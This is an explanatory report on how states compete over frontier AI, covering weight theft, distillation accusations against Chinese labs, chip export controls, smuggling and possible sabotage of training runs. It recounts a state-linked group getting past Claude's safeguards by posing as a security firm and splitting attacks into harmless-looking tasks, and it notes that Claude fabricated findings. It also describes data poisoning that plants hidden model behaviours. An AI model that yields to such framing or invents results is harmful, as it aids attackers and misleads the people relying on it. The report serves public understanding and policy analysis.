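In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online, about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked the weights of one of its models. Both leaks began with someone who already had permission to use the model. The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from staff discussions, but not from the systems that held its models. OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

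The standard work on the theft of model weights is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues. It describes 38 ways to steal them, including using stolen passwords, bribing staff, tampering with hardware and breaking into the building. It sorts attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and defines five security levels, each of which should probably stop attackers in the matching class and any less capable ones.

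| Attacker | Resources for one operation | Security level needed |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | 1 |
| Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | 2 |
| Criminal gangs and malicious insiders | About 10 experts, several months, up to $1 million | 3 |
| Leading spy agencies, in routine operations | About 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | 4 |
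| The most capable spy agencies, in operations of the highest priority | About 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | 5 |

A government that believed a rival's model would decide the balance of power would presumably make it a top-priority target. Nevo and colleagues judged that nobody could yet reach level 5, and that a company would probably need help from its country's security services to get there.

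The developers' statements do not contradict this. In May 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, strengthened its protection of model weights against criminals and other non-state attackers, but explicitly excluded state programmes that specifically target the company. When it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it cited RAND's judgement that level 5 was not currently possible. Google DeepMind uses the RAND levels in its safety framework and recommends higher ones as models become more dangerous, but the framework does not show how secure its systems are now.

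Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold its models' weights, which makes such large files slow to steal. If the weights filled a terabyte, a thief could copy them in about 17 minutes over a connection that carries a gigabyte per second. With outgoing traffic capped at a megabyte per second, the theft would take more than 11 days, giving the defender a chance to notice. The cap does little against a thief who can walk out with a disk, so Anthropic also requires more than one person to approve access.

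### A state-linked hacking campaign that used Claude

RAND classifies attackers by how many skilled people they can spare, but AI may be making that a worse guide to what they can do. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic said with high confidence that the group was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group broke into a few of its targets.

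The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a security firm testing its clients' defences and by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked harmless one at a time. Claude then mapped the targets' networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and sorted through the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People stepped in at a few points, such as to approve the move from scouting to breaking in. Claude sometimes made up findings, such as passwords that did not work, or presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results.

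The group used Anthropic's product to steal from others and, according to Anthropic, stole nothing from the company itself. But the same methods could also be used against an AI developer, and they let a small team attempt attacks that once required a large one. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic published too few technical details for others to confirm the attribution or the estimate of how much Claude did alone. China's government regularly denies accusations of hacking and says it opposes the practice.

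### What China accuses the United States of

The best-supported claim that the United States hacked a Chinese technology company comes from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, not from the Chinese government. In 2014 the *New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* used them to report that the NSA had broken into the servers of the telecommunications company Huawei, taken source code and read executives' email. The agency wanted to find out whether Huawei worked for the Chinese military, and to use Huawei's equipment to spy on its foreign customers.

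China's own accusations have become more frequent since. In December 2024 its national centre for responding to cyberattacks said that hackers it suspected of belonging to an American intelligence agency had stolen trade secrets from an advanced materials institute and a large energy and digital technology company. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of using 42 specialised tools against the centre that keeps China's official time. The American embassy did not address the details and called China the most active cyber threat to American networks. China says it has solid evidence, but its attributions are as hard for outsiders to check as Anthropic's.

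In January 2025, as its R1 model was becoming famous, the AI developer DeepSeek restricted new registrations because of what it called large-scale malicious attacks. A Chinese security company traced attacks on DeepSeek's service to internet addresses in the United States, and state media repeated the claim. Flooding a website with traffic does not steal anything, and the addresses are weak evidence of who was responsible, since attackers routinely work through hijacked or rented computers in other countries.

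American governments have long maintained that they spy for national security and do not steal trade secrets to help American companies. That distinction may be hard to maintain for frontier AI, because a model can be both a commercial product and a military asset, so files stolen for defence could also be used for profit. But the United States has less to gain from stealing weights, because leading Chinese developers release many of their models openly.

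### How distillation works

A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability and then choosing one. In the classic form of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, a strong "teacher" model supplies its full list of probabilities to a weaker "student". If the teacher gives token x the probability p(x) and the student gives it q(x), training adjusts the student to reduce −Σ p(x) log q(x), a sum over all possible tokens that is smallest when the two lists agree. The student therefore also learns about the tokens the teacher did not choose, such as which of two wrong answers was closer to being right.

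Customers of a commercial model usually see only the text it writes, not the probabilities it assigned to each possible token. A rival therefore collects many answers and trains its own model to predict them, reducing −log q(x) for each token x in the answers, where q(x) is the probability that model assigns to x. A single answer carries much less information than the probabilities behind it, but with enough answers the rival's model comes to assign high probability to the same text as the original.

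The rival starts with a weaker model that has already learned language and general knowledge from vast amounts of text. It writes thousands of prompts about a skill it wants that model to learn, such as repairing software, and sends them to the stronger model. It asks for the reasoning as well as the result, because the weaker model can learn a method from a worked solution and apply it to other problems. The rival discards answers that fail a check, such as code that does not run, and trains the weaker model on the rest. It can also have the stronger model grade the weaker model's attempts and use the grades as rewards in training.

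In January 2025 DeepSeek published a test of how much a model gains by learning from a stronger one, in this case its own R1. It trained a mid-sized model from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1's help. That model solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a hard American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1 itself. When DeepSeek had a model of the same size learn by trial and error, without help from a stronger model, it solved 47 per cent. So for a model of that size, learning from R1 closed most of the gap that independent training had left. Even a small number of examples can help. *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, reports that 1,000 worked solutions from a Google model greatly improved another Alibaba model's mathematics.

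These successes relied on a capable student model and a narrow skill. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained weaker models on ChatGPT's answers across many subjects. These models picked up ChatGPT's fluent, confident style and at first impressed human judges, but they barely improved on tasks that the copied answers did not cover. The researchers concluded that a developer would do better to build a stronger model to begin with.

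Distillation also doesn't give the rival the teacher's weights, its internal design, or the chips and software for training something like it. Many developers now hide or summarise their models' reasoning, which is the most instructive part of the output. A student model that only imitates its teacher has no obvious way to overtake it. DeepSeek acknowledged this in its own report, writing that going beyond the current limits might still take stronger starting models and more training by trial and error.

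### The American accusations

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek.

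Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies went through resellers that run large networks of accounts and replace any that Anthropic closes. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at a time and mixed the distillers' requests with those of ordinary customers. The totals average roughly 700 exchanges per account, which would not be unusual for a busy programmer. Anthropic says it spotted the campaigns because near-identical prompts arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same few skills.

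If the details are accurate, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produces the kind of worked solutions that are best for training a student model. It also asked for politically safe replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

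Anthropic says that it traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and other records, and that the data for some Moonshot accounts matched the public profiles of senior staff. It did not publish the underlying records with its conclusions. It also competes with these companies and lobbies for tighter limits on chip exports, which it says the findings support. However, Just Security reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. None of the three accused companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

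In a White House memo of 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, as quoted in PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. The entities used tens of thousands of proxy accounts and tricked models into exposing proprietary information, according to the memo passage in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. The Chinese embassy called the claims "pure slander".

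On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a much more detailed joint advisory. They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named, and wrote that the six had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. CyberScoop quoted the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

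SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the fullest account of the methods. U.S. agencies allege that StepFun spread its requests over a pool of employees' accounts, and that MiniMax tried to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product. They say Moonshot used answers from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. They advise American developers to give suspected distillers worse answers without telling them, so that the distillers don't switch accounts. The risk is that a developer will do the same to an honest customer who asks a lot of questions.

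According to SecureWorld, the agencies allege that a campaign that began in late 2024 contributed to the training of DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and they list the American models it targeted. Most of those models, including every listed version of Claude and GPT-5, came out after DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month. They could have helped DeepSeek improve later versions, but not the original releases that startled the American stock market in January 2025. Of the listed models, only early GPT-4 variants could have contributed to those releases.

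China also answers that distillation is common practice. Its accusers accept the technique. Anthropic calls it widely used and legitimate, and distils its own models to make cheaper ones. Anthropic and the agencies object to the use of false accounts to take a competitor's work on a huge scale, against its terms and despite its ban on Chinese customers. That distinction is reasonable, and calling distillation normal does not answer the charge of fraud. But it is disputable whether buying a model's answers and learning from them counts as "theft". AI companies are also in an awkward position to complain, because they trained their own models on other people's writing without asking. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) reported that American technology companies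 also disagree with one another about the dispute.

### Did the Chinese state do it?

The agencies wrote that the six companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld points out that the agencies offered no direct evidence of state direction or coordination, and presented even the awareness as an inference. News reports have sometimes claimed more. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) described the culprits as "China-backed", although the Kratsios memo refers to entities based in China, which does not establish that the state directed them.

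There are reasons to suspect that the Chinese state ran the distillation campaigns. A 2017 Chinese law obliges organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and the Communist Party has many ways to put pressure on private companies. If a Chinese developer improves its model by distillation, the army and the security services can probably use the result. The state could therefore have asked for such campaigns and could benefit from them, but this is far from proof that it ran them.

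Some of the agencies' own evidence suggests ordinary commerce instead. The companies bought access on a grey market that gets around both China's restrictions on foreign models and America's restrictions on Chinese users. They also seem to have worked separately, because several of them extracted much the same skills from the same models, whereas a state programme could have gathered the data once and shared it. Six competitors who each wanted a better product would have behaved much as the agencies describe. China's government might still have known and let it happen, and since the public accusations of 2026 it cannot plausibly claim not to know.

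Prosecutors in the Ding case had the same difficulty before a judge. They could prove that he stole for a Chinese company, but not that he meant to help the Chinese government when he stole. Neither case rules out theft by the Chinese state, because a spy agency that stole weights competently would leave much less evidence than an engineer pitching to investors or a company sending millions of requests.

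### How much of China's progress comes from copying?

Anthropic claims that the Chinese companies' rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". The agencies go further, calling distillation the core of the companies' strategy. To judge how much distillation helps, one would need to know how much weaker the Chinese models would be without it, and neither Anthropic nor the agencies have published an estimate.

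The volumes differ so much that one answer is unlikely to fit every company. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude are fewer than a fifth of the number of examples it used to train a mid-sized model on R1's output. Even at 10,000 tokens each, they would amount to 1.5 billion tokens, about 0.01 per cent of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek says it used to train V3. That comparison understates their value, because a small amount of well-chosen material late in training can change a model's behaviour a great deal. DeepSeek may also have taken more from other American models. MiniMax allegedly had over 80 times as many exchanges with Claude, concentrated on programming and the use of software tools. These plausibly made a large difference to a model MiniMax was training for those skills.

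DeepSeek denies that R1 learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. In the peer-reviewed version of its R1 paper, published in *Nature* in September 2025, it conceded only that the web pages in its training data may have contained text generated by those models. Other researchers have since reproduced, on a smaller scale, the central finding that a model can learn to reason by trial and error if it is rewarded for correct answers. Their work shows that the published method works without such copying, though it does not prove that DeepSeek did none.

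DeepSeek has also published ways to cut the memory and computation that a model needs, and developers elsewhere have adopted some of them. It could not have learned these methods from Claude's or GPT's answers, because the answers do not reveal how a model works inside. The analysis in Just Security argues that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone", which is likely, but engineering could still account for much of them.

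Both sides in this argument have cited the $5.6 million that V3 supposedly cost to train. The agencies call the figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data that DeepSeek got through distillation. DeepSeek had already warned in its own report that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, so it doesn't measure the cost of catching up with the United States, whether or not DeepSeek copied.

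Distillation gives a country short of chips some of the benefit of computing power it was not allowed to buy. This complicates Anthropic's argument that export limits hold distillation back because doing it at scale takes advanced chips. The rival does need chips to train the student. But the American developer has already done the most expensive part, the trial and error that made the teacher so capable, on its machines, and the teacher also computes its answers there.

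Distillation probably makes catching up cheaper and faster for Chinese developers, and helps them most with skills that an American model has just demonstrated, such as long programming tasks. It seems to explain much less of how they built capable models in the first place. If American developers manage to block distillation, the pace of Chinese releases over the following year would be better evidence of how much it helped than anything either government has published, although changes in the supply of chips would make the effect harder to isolate.

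## How can a government use bribery, threats and economic pressure against a rival's project?

A hostile government can bribe, threaten or hire away a rival project's researchers, or use trade law to stop their employers from getting chips. The United States has used trade law heavily against Chinese AI developers. Most of what is known about bribery and threats comes from other parts of the technology industry.

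### How intelligence services recruit people

People usually spy for money, out of conviction, under pressure or to feel important. An intelligence officer looks for someone with access, learns what that person wants or fears, and asks for something harmless before asking for secrets. By then the recruit may have broken a rule at work and have something to hide.

Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security (MSS), used a paid talk to approach an engineer at GE Aviation, an American maker of jet engines. In 2017 the engineer accepted an invitation to speak at a university in Nanjing and received $3,500. Xu, using a false name, later asked him for design information and then for a list of the files on his work laptop. By then the engineer was cooperating with the FBI. Belgian police arrested Xu in 2018 when he came to meet the engineer, and an American court sentenced him to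 20 years in prison.

Bribes can be small compared with what they buy. A Saudi official gave Ahmad Abouammo, a manager at Twitter, a luxury watch and about $300,000, and Abouammo looked up private details of accounts that criticised the Saudi government. A jury convicted him in 2022. Such sums may not tempt the highest-paid AI researchers, but technicians and contractors on ordinary salaries can also have access to valuable systems.

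Some governments pressure people through their relatives. In 2023 a New York jury convicted three men over a Chinese campaign to make a former official living in New Jersey return to China. The campaign brought his elderly father from China to persuade him. A government could also use this kind of pressure to make a researcher hand over files.

China's talent programmes operate mostly in the open. They offer scientists abroad a salary, a laboratory and a title in return for working in China, often part-time. The Harvard chemist Charles Lieber had a contract worth up to $50,000 a month with a university in Wuhan. He was free to take the job, but he was convicted in 2021 of lying about it and hiding the income. Linwei Ding applied to a Shanghai programme only after he had begun copying Google's files, so the application can't explain why he started.

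A government can also drive away talent by being too suspicious. In 1950 American officials accused the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen of being a communist and kept him under surveillance for five years. They then let him go to China, where he led the development of the country's first missiles.

### The Nvidia affair

In November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, after admitting an extramarital affair. The woman was Alice Huang, no relation, a former senior executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips. *US tracked Alice Huang's contacts with China spy agency during Nvidia affair* (Swan, Barnes and Haberman, 2026) reported that she was in touch with an officer of China's Ministry of State Security from spring 2025 until autumn 2026. The *New York Times* had already reported that a classified American memo indicated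 the ministry had recruited her to target him, but Reuters could not verify this, according to *What we know about Chinese businesswoman Alice Huang* (The Standard, 2026).

American intelligence officials were more cautious when they briefed congressional staff later that month. According to CBS News' *Chinese intel may have surveilled Alice Huang amid affair with Nvidia CEO*, they had no indication so far that the ministry had assigned her to collect information on him, or that she had passed it anything of significant value. They said the ministry might have been watching her too. Tatlow (2026), in *What Kind of 'Asset' Was Alice Huang—and What Did China Want?*, had written that the ministry seemed to have achieved "a massive intelligence coup". That claim goes well beyond the evidence the officials described.

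China denies that Alice Huang is a spy. Jensen Huang, whom Nvidia's board reinstated after less than two weeks, told senators that he did not believe she was one. He wrote in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that he never gave her confidential information. A spy agency could use a secret affair to blackmail an executive, but no public evidence shows that anyone did so here. The ministry does have reason to be interested in Nvidia. In April 2026, its minister added overcoming technology "blockades" to its official tasks, according to The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia Chip Scandal*.

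### No known case inside a frontier AI laboratory

No public court case or official account appears to show a government bribing, blackmailing or threatening an employee of a frontier AI laboratory. Ding worked at one, but prosecutors did not show that a government had recruited him. The absence of known cases is only weakly reassuring, since the public knows about Xu's attempt only because it failed.

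The United States also recruits sources, sometimes through public advertising. In May 2025 the CIA published two videos in Mandarin for Chinese officials. One targeted senior officials who feared a purge, and the other targeted junior officials disillusioned with serving the elite. The agency's director, John Ratcliffe, said the videos were meant to get officials to steal secrets. China's foreign ministry condemned the videos as a provocation. They did not single out AI researchers, but an official who deals with AI companies could be just as useful. Recruits face severe risks. The *New York Times* reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 of the CIA's sources between 2010 and 2012.

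China has responded to the risk of losing AI talent by making it harder to leave the country. In 2025 it advised leading AI researchers and founders to avoid the United States. By May 2026 some of those at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval for any trip abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, which relies on anonymous sources. In September China extended the requirement to the spouses and children of certain executives, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). The same month it introduced exit bans for people it considers a danger to its "industrial or technological security" (quoted in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

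These limits make it harder for a foreign agency to meet a researcher or for a foreign company to hire one. A researcher whose family must stay behind is also less likely to defect. But The Straits Times points out that ambitious engineers may now go abroad earlier in their careers, before they are important enough for the state to stop them.

### Why chips are a point of pressure

Nvidia depends on the Taiwanese company TSMC to make its most advanced chips, and TSMC depends on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and the Netherlands has never allowed it to sell them to China. Denying China chips limits what its developers can do now, and without the machines it can make fewer good chips for itself later.

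American controls require exporters to get a licence before they send certain chips to China. The controls also cover many chips made abroad, because the United States claims authority over foreign products that rely on American technology or software. Exporters also need a licence to send a wide range of American goods to organisations on the Commerce Department's Entity List, and often can't get one. In March 2025 the department added 80 organisations to the list, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, according to TRT Global's *US targets China's AI and tech firms in latest trade restrictions*.

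The main measure of a chip is its total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations it does per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. Since 2023, data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more have needed a licence for export to China. Some weaker chips also need one if their TPP is high enough relative to their area.

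The first controls, in October 2022, had also limited how fast chips could exchange data. Nvidia responded by making versions for China that exchanged data more slowly. A year later the government replaced that limit with one on performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes. Nvidia then designed the H20, a much weaker chip that met the new limits.

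### Washington's changes of course

The Biden administration's last major step, in January 2025, was the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, set quotas for many countries and controlled model weights. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The administration also stopped sales of H20 chips to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. Dagens Næringsliv's *Nvidia-sjefen erstatter Musk som Kinas brobygger til USA* quotes the commerce secretary arguing that the sales would make Chinese developers depend on American technology. In December, President Trump said he would allow sales of the far stronger H200 in return for 25 per cent of the proceeds.

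Although Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips, it appeared that they could rent them abroad throughout this period. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this to the sudden rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the top importers of AI chips. In January 2025 the analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide in early 2024. He thought much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

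A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts such rentals. It requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance), according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A data centre that already has the chips also needs permission to start renting them out this way. The limit equals about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model in under two months on 2,048 chips of the same speed, so a company at the limit would need about five months to repeat that run. The leading models of 2026 took far more computing power.

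The rule's threshold applies to one data centre or to several that are linked, so a company might avoid it by renting fewer chips at each of many unlinked sites. This would be of little use for a big training run, because the chips must constantly exchange data, but it could work well for serving customers. The rule also exempts systems that recommend products and videos, and a regulator may struggle to check what the chips are being used for.

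Its legal basis is also uncertain. The Commerce Department had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and had asked Congress for new powers, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The department now says that its 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals.

### Smuggling

In October 2025 the Houston businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling offences. Between October 2024 and May 2025 they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. The Cipher Brief reports that the scheme used false shipping records and received more than $50 million in transfers from China. At around $30,000 each, $160 million would buy roughly 5,000 chips.

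The total smuggled is much larger but very uncertain. In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The *Financial Times* reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025. Such estimates rely on sellers' advertisements, trade records and interviews.

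Megaspeed might be a much bigger case than Hao Global. Head Topics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions* cites a Bloomberg figure that Megaspeed and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025. That total covers all their imports, whether or not any were smuggled, and some of the chips served Chinese customers from data centres in South-east Asia. American authorities began investigating in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List only in November 2026. Megaspeed denies breaking export law.

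Jensen Huang told the Senate in December that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China, according to Los Angeles Times' *'I need to be more careful'* (2026). He said Nvidia had not found proof that Megaspeed had done so. Nvidia now has software to help detect smuggling, though Huang says no company can stop it alone. Congress is considering two bipartisan bills that would tighten chip export controls, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

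### How China pushes back

China refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, electronics and the machines that make chips. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, it began to require export licences for seven of them. Within weeks, magnet shortages were interrupting car production abroad. In October it announced much wider controls, under which officials would decide case by case whether to allow exports for making advanced chips or for AI with possible military uses.

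The October controls came ten days after the United States introduced its Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half-owned by listed ones. After talks, each government suspended its new measure for a year. The American suspension ends on 10 November 2026 (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). China had shown that it could get Washington to suspend an export restriction, although the main limits on chips stayed in place.

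China also stops foreigners from buying its AI companies. In December 2025 Meta announced it was paying about $2 billion for Manus, an AI agent developer that had moved its headquarters and main team from China to Singapore. Chinese regulators began reviewing the deal in January, barred two of the founders from leaving China in March and ordered the parties to undo the purchase in April, as The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* reports. A person briefed on the order told the *Financial Times* that it was mainly a warning, because a completed deal is hard to reverse.

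But Meta did reverse the deal. By June it had cut its operational and data links with Manus, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026). In August Manus announced that it was becoming independent again, as *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reports. China's government still had power over the deal after Manus moved to Singapore, probably largely because the company's founders were in China.

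### The threat of sanctions over distillation

In July 2026 Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of using distillation to develop Kimi K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then warned that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for such conduct. Moonshot attributed K3's gains to its own changes to the model's architecture. China's commerce ministry accused the United States of "AI hegemonism" and threatened countermeasures, according to The Indian Express' *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes*. CNN quoted Bessent's threat again in September, when the FBI and two other agencies published an advisory on distillation.

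The United States has been slow to act against distillation. The Commerce Department added nobody to the Entity List between October 2025 and the Megaspeed decision of November 2026, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*. That decision covered a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, which has been accused of distillation, but the listing was over chips. Alibaba called it a mistake. The State Department's October sanctions were over the files Ding stole from Google. Officials may have had a reason to wait, because Trump was due to host Xi Jinping soon after the advisory appeared.

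American developers have themselves blocked accounts they suspect of distillation. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects this to hurt some Chinese developers soonest, because they use other models' answers to refine their own between major releases. Losing rented chips matters more for the long training runs that produce a new flagship model.

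### Does the pressure slow a rival?

Chinese developers have complained about a shortage of chips for years. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. An American official estimated in 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, whereas Nvidia sells millions a year. Official American estimates of Chinese output could be too low, but they fit how hard Chinese companies have tried to rent and smuggle foreign chips.

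There are early signs that the November rule may have an effect. VOA cites a Reuters report that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, expected in November, was late and that the new restrictions could push it into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot said the gap between its major models could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its foreign computing power. But the rule had been in force for only a week when Reuters reported Zhipu's delay, and some data centres may keep serving existing customers until February 2027 while they seek permission, so something else probably caused at least part of the delay.

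Jensen Huang argues that the controls have failed. In May 2025 he said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent since the start of the Biden administration, and that the restrictions had given Chinese rivals the energy and government support to develop faster, according to TRT Global's *Kontrol ekspor AS atas chip AI ke China adalah 'kegagalan'*. He wants to sell chips to China, but other evidence partly supports him. *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*, in The Decoder, cites the research firm IDC as saying that Chinese companies now hold 41 per cent of the domestic market for AI chips.

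A larger share of a restricted market does not mean that China has enough chips, or that they are as good as Nvidia's. China was also pursuing self-reliance before the controls, and set up a state fund for its chip industry in 2014. But the chip controls brought Huawei more customers, because Chinese developers that could have bought from Nvidia now had a reason to put up with Huawei's weaker chips and help improve the software for them. The controls on chipmaking machines have the opposite effect, because they make it harder for Huawei's suppliers to meet that demand.

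Good Chinese models do not prove that the controls are useless either. Kratsios alleges that Moonshot had access to servers in Thailand with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are far better than anything it could lawfully buy at home, and that it probably trained its models on them. If so, gaps in the controls helped Moonshot build K3. Washington has also changed its rules so often that a strict, steady policy has never been tested.

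Both arguments can be right over different periods. Chan expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen at first, but China's AI industry to become harder to cut off later. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, calls 2027 critical for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western systems. A government that believes the next two years will decide the contest may accept that later risk. If the contest lasts for decades, the controls could leave it with a stronger competitor that no longer needs its chips.

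## Could a state secretly sabotage a rival's training run?

A state that feared a rival's next model could try to spoil the training run that produces it, by hacking into the developer's computers or using someone on the staff. Unlike chip controls, which slow down a whole country's developers over years, sabotage could hit one project at a chosen moment. If the developer blamed bad luck or its own mistakes, the state would escape retaliation.

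No government or AI developer appears to have publicly confirmed that a state has secretly sabotaged a rival's training run. The debate relies on strategy papers, laboratory experiments and tests of how well AI can hack.

### What a saboteur could interfere with

A model's weights start out as random numbers. The computers give the model a batch of text, measure how badly it predicts each next token, and adjust the weights so that it would do slightly better. In the simplest form, each step is w′ = w − ηg, where w is the current weights, w′ the new ones, η the size of the step, and g the gradient (the direction in which the error grows fastest). A large run repeats this step a huge number of times. The software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of everything it needs to resume, so that a crash destroys only hours of work.

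Hendrycks and colleagues list ways to interfere with almost every part of this process. Bribed or blackmailed insiders could tamper with the data or the weights. Hackers could corrupt the gradients or disrupt the software that deals with faulty chips. In a more open attack, they could delete code, or disable the cooling system or a nearby power plant.

| Target | Likely effect on the finished model | What might reveal it |
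|---|---|---|
| Training data | Weaker at some skills, or a hidden behaviour that appears only in certain conditions | Screening the data, testing the model |
| Weights or gradients | Weaker in general, or useless | Error that stops falling as expected |
| Training code | Anything from slower learning to a worse model | Reviewing changes, repeating a small run |
| Chips | Little, if failures only interrupt the run; worse, if chips return wrong numbers unnoticed | Unusual failure rates, repeating a calculation on other chips |
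| Cooling or power | None, but the model arrives late | The shutdown itself |

A state might also prefer to corrupt a rival's model and let the project continue. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, call this "subversion" and reserve "sabotage" for attacks that make a model less capable. They imagine Chinese spies in 2028 getting poisoned data into an American programming model, which then writes subtle security flaws into American software. The developer finds out nine months after release, and by then nobody can tell which code is safe. Such an attack would do enormous damage, but it wouldn't delay the model. A government that fears the model itself would need to weaken or delay it.

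### Why the damage could pass for bad luck

Training runs vary even without interference, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this gives cover to many cyberattacks. Hardware also fails often in large training runs. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, or roughly one every three hours. It traced about 78 per cent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. If a saboteur made chips fail slightly more often, the extra failures could be hard to distinguish from ordinary ones.

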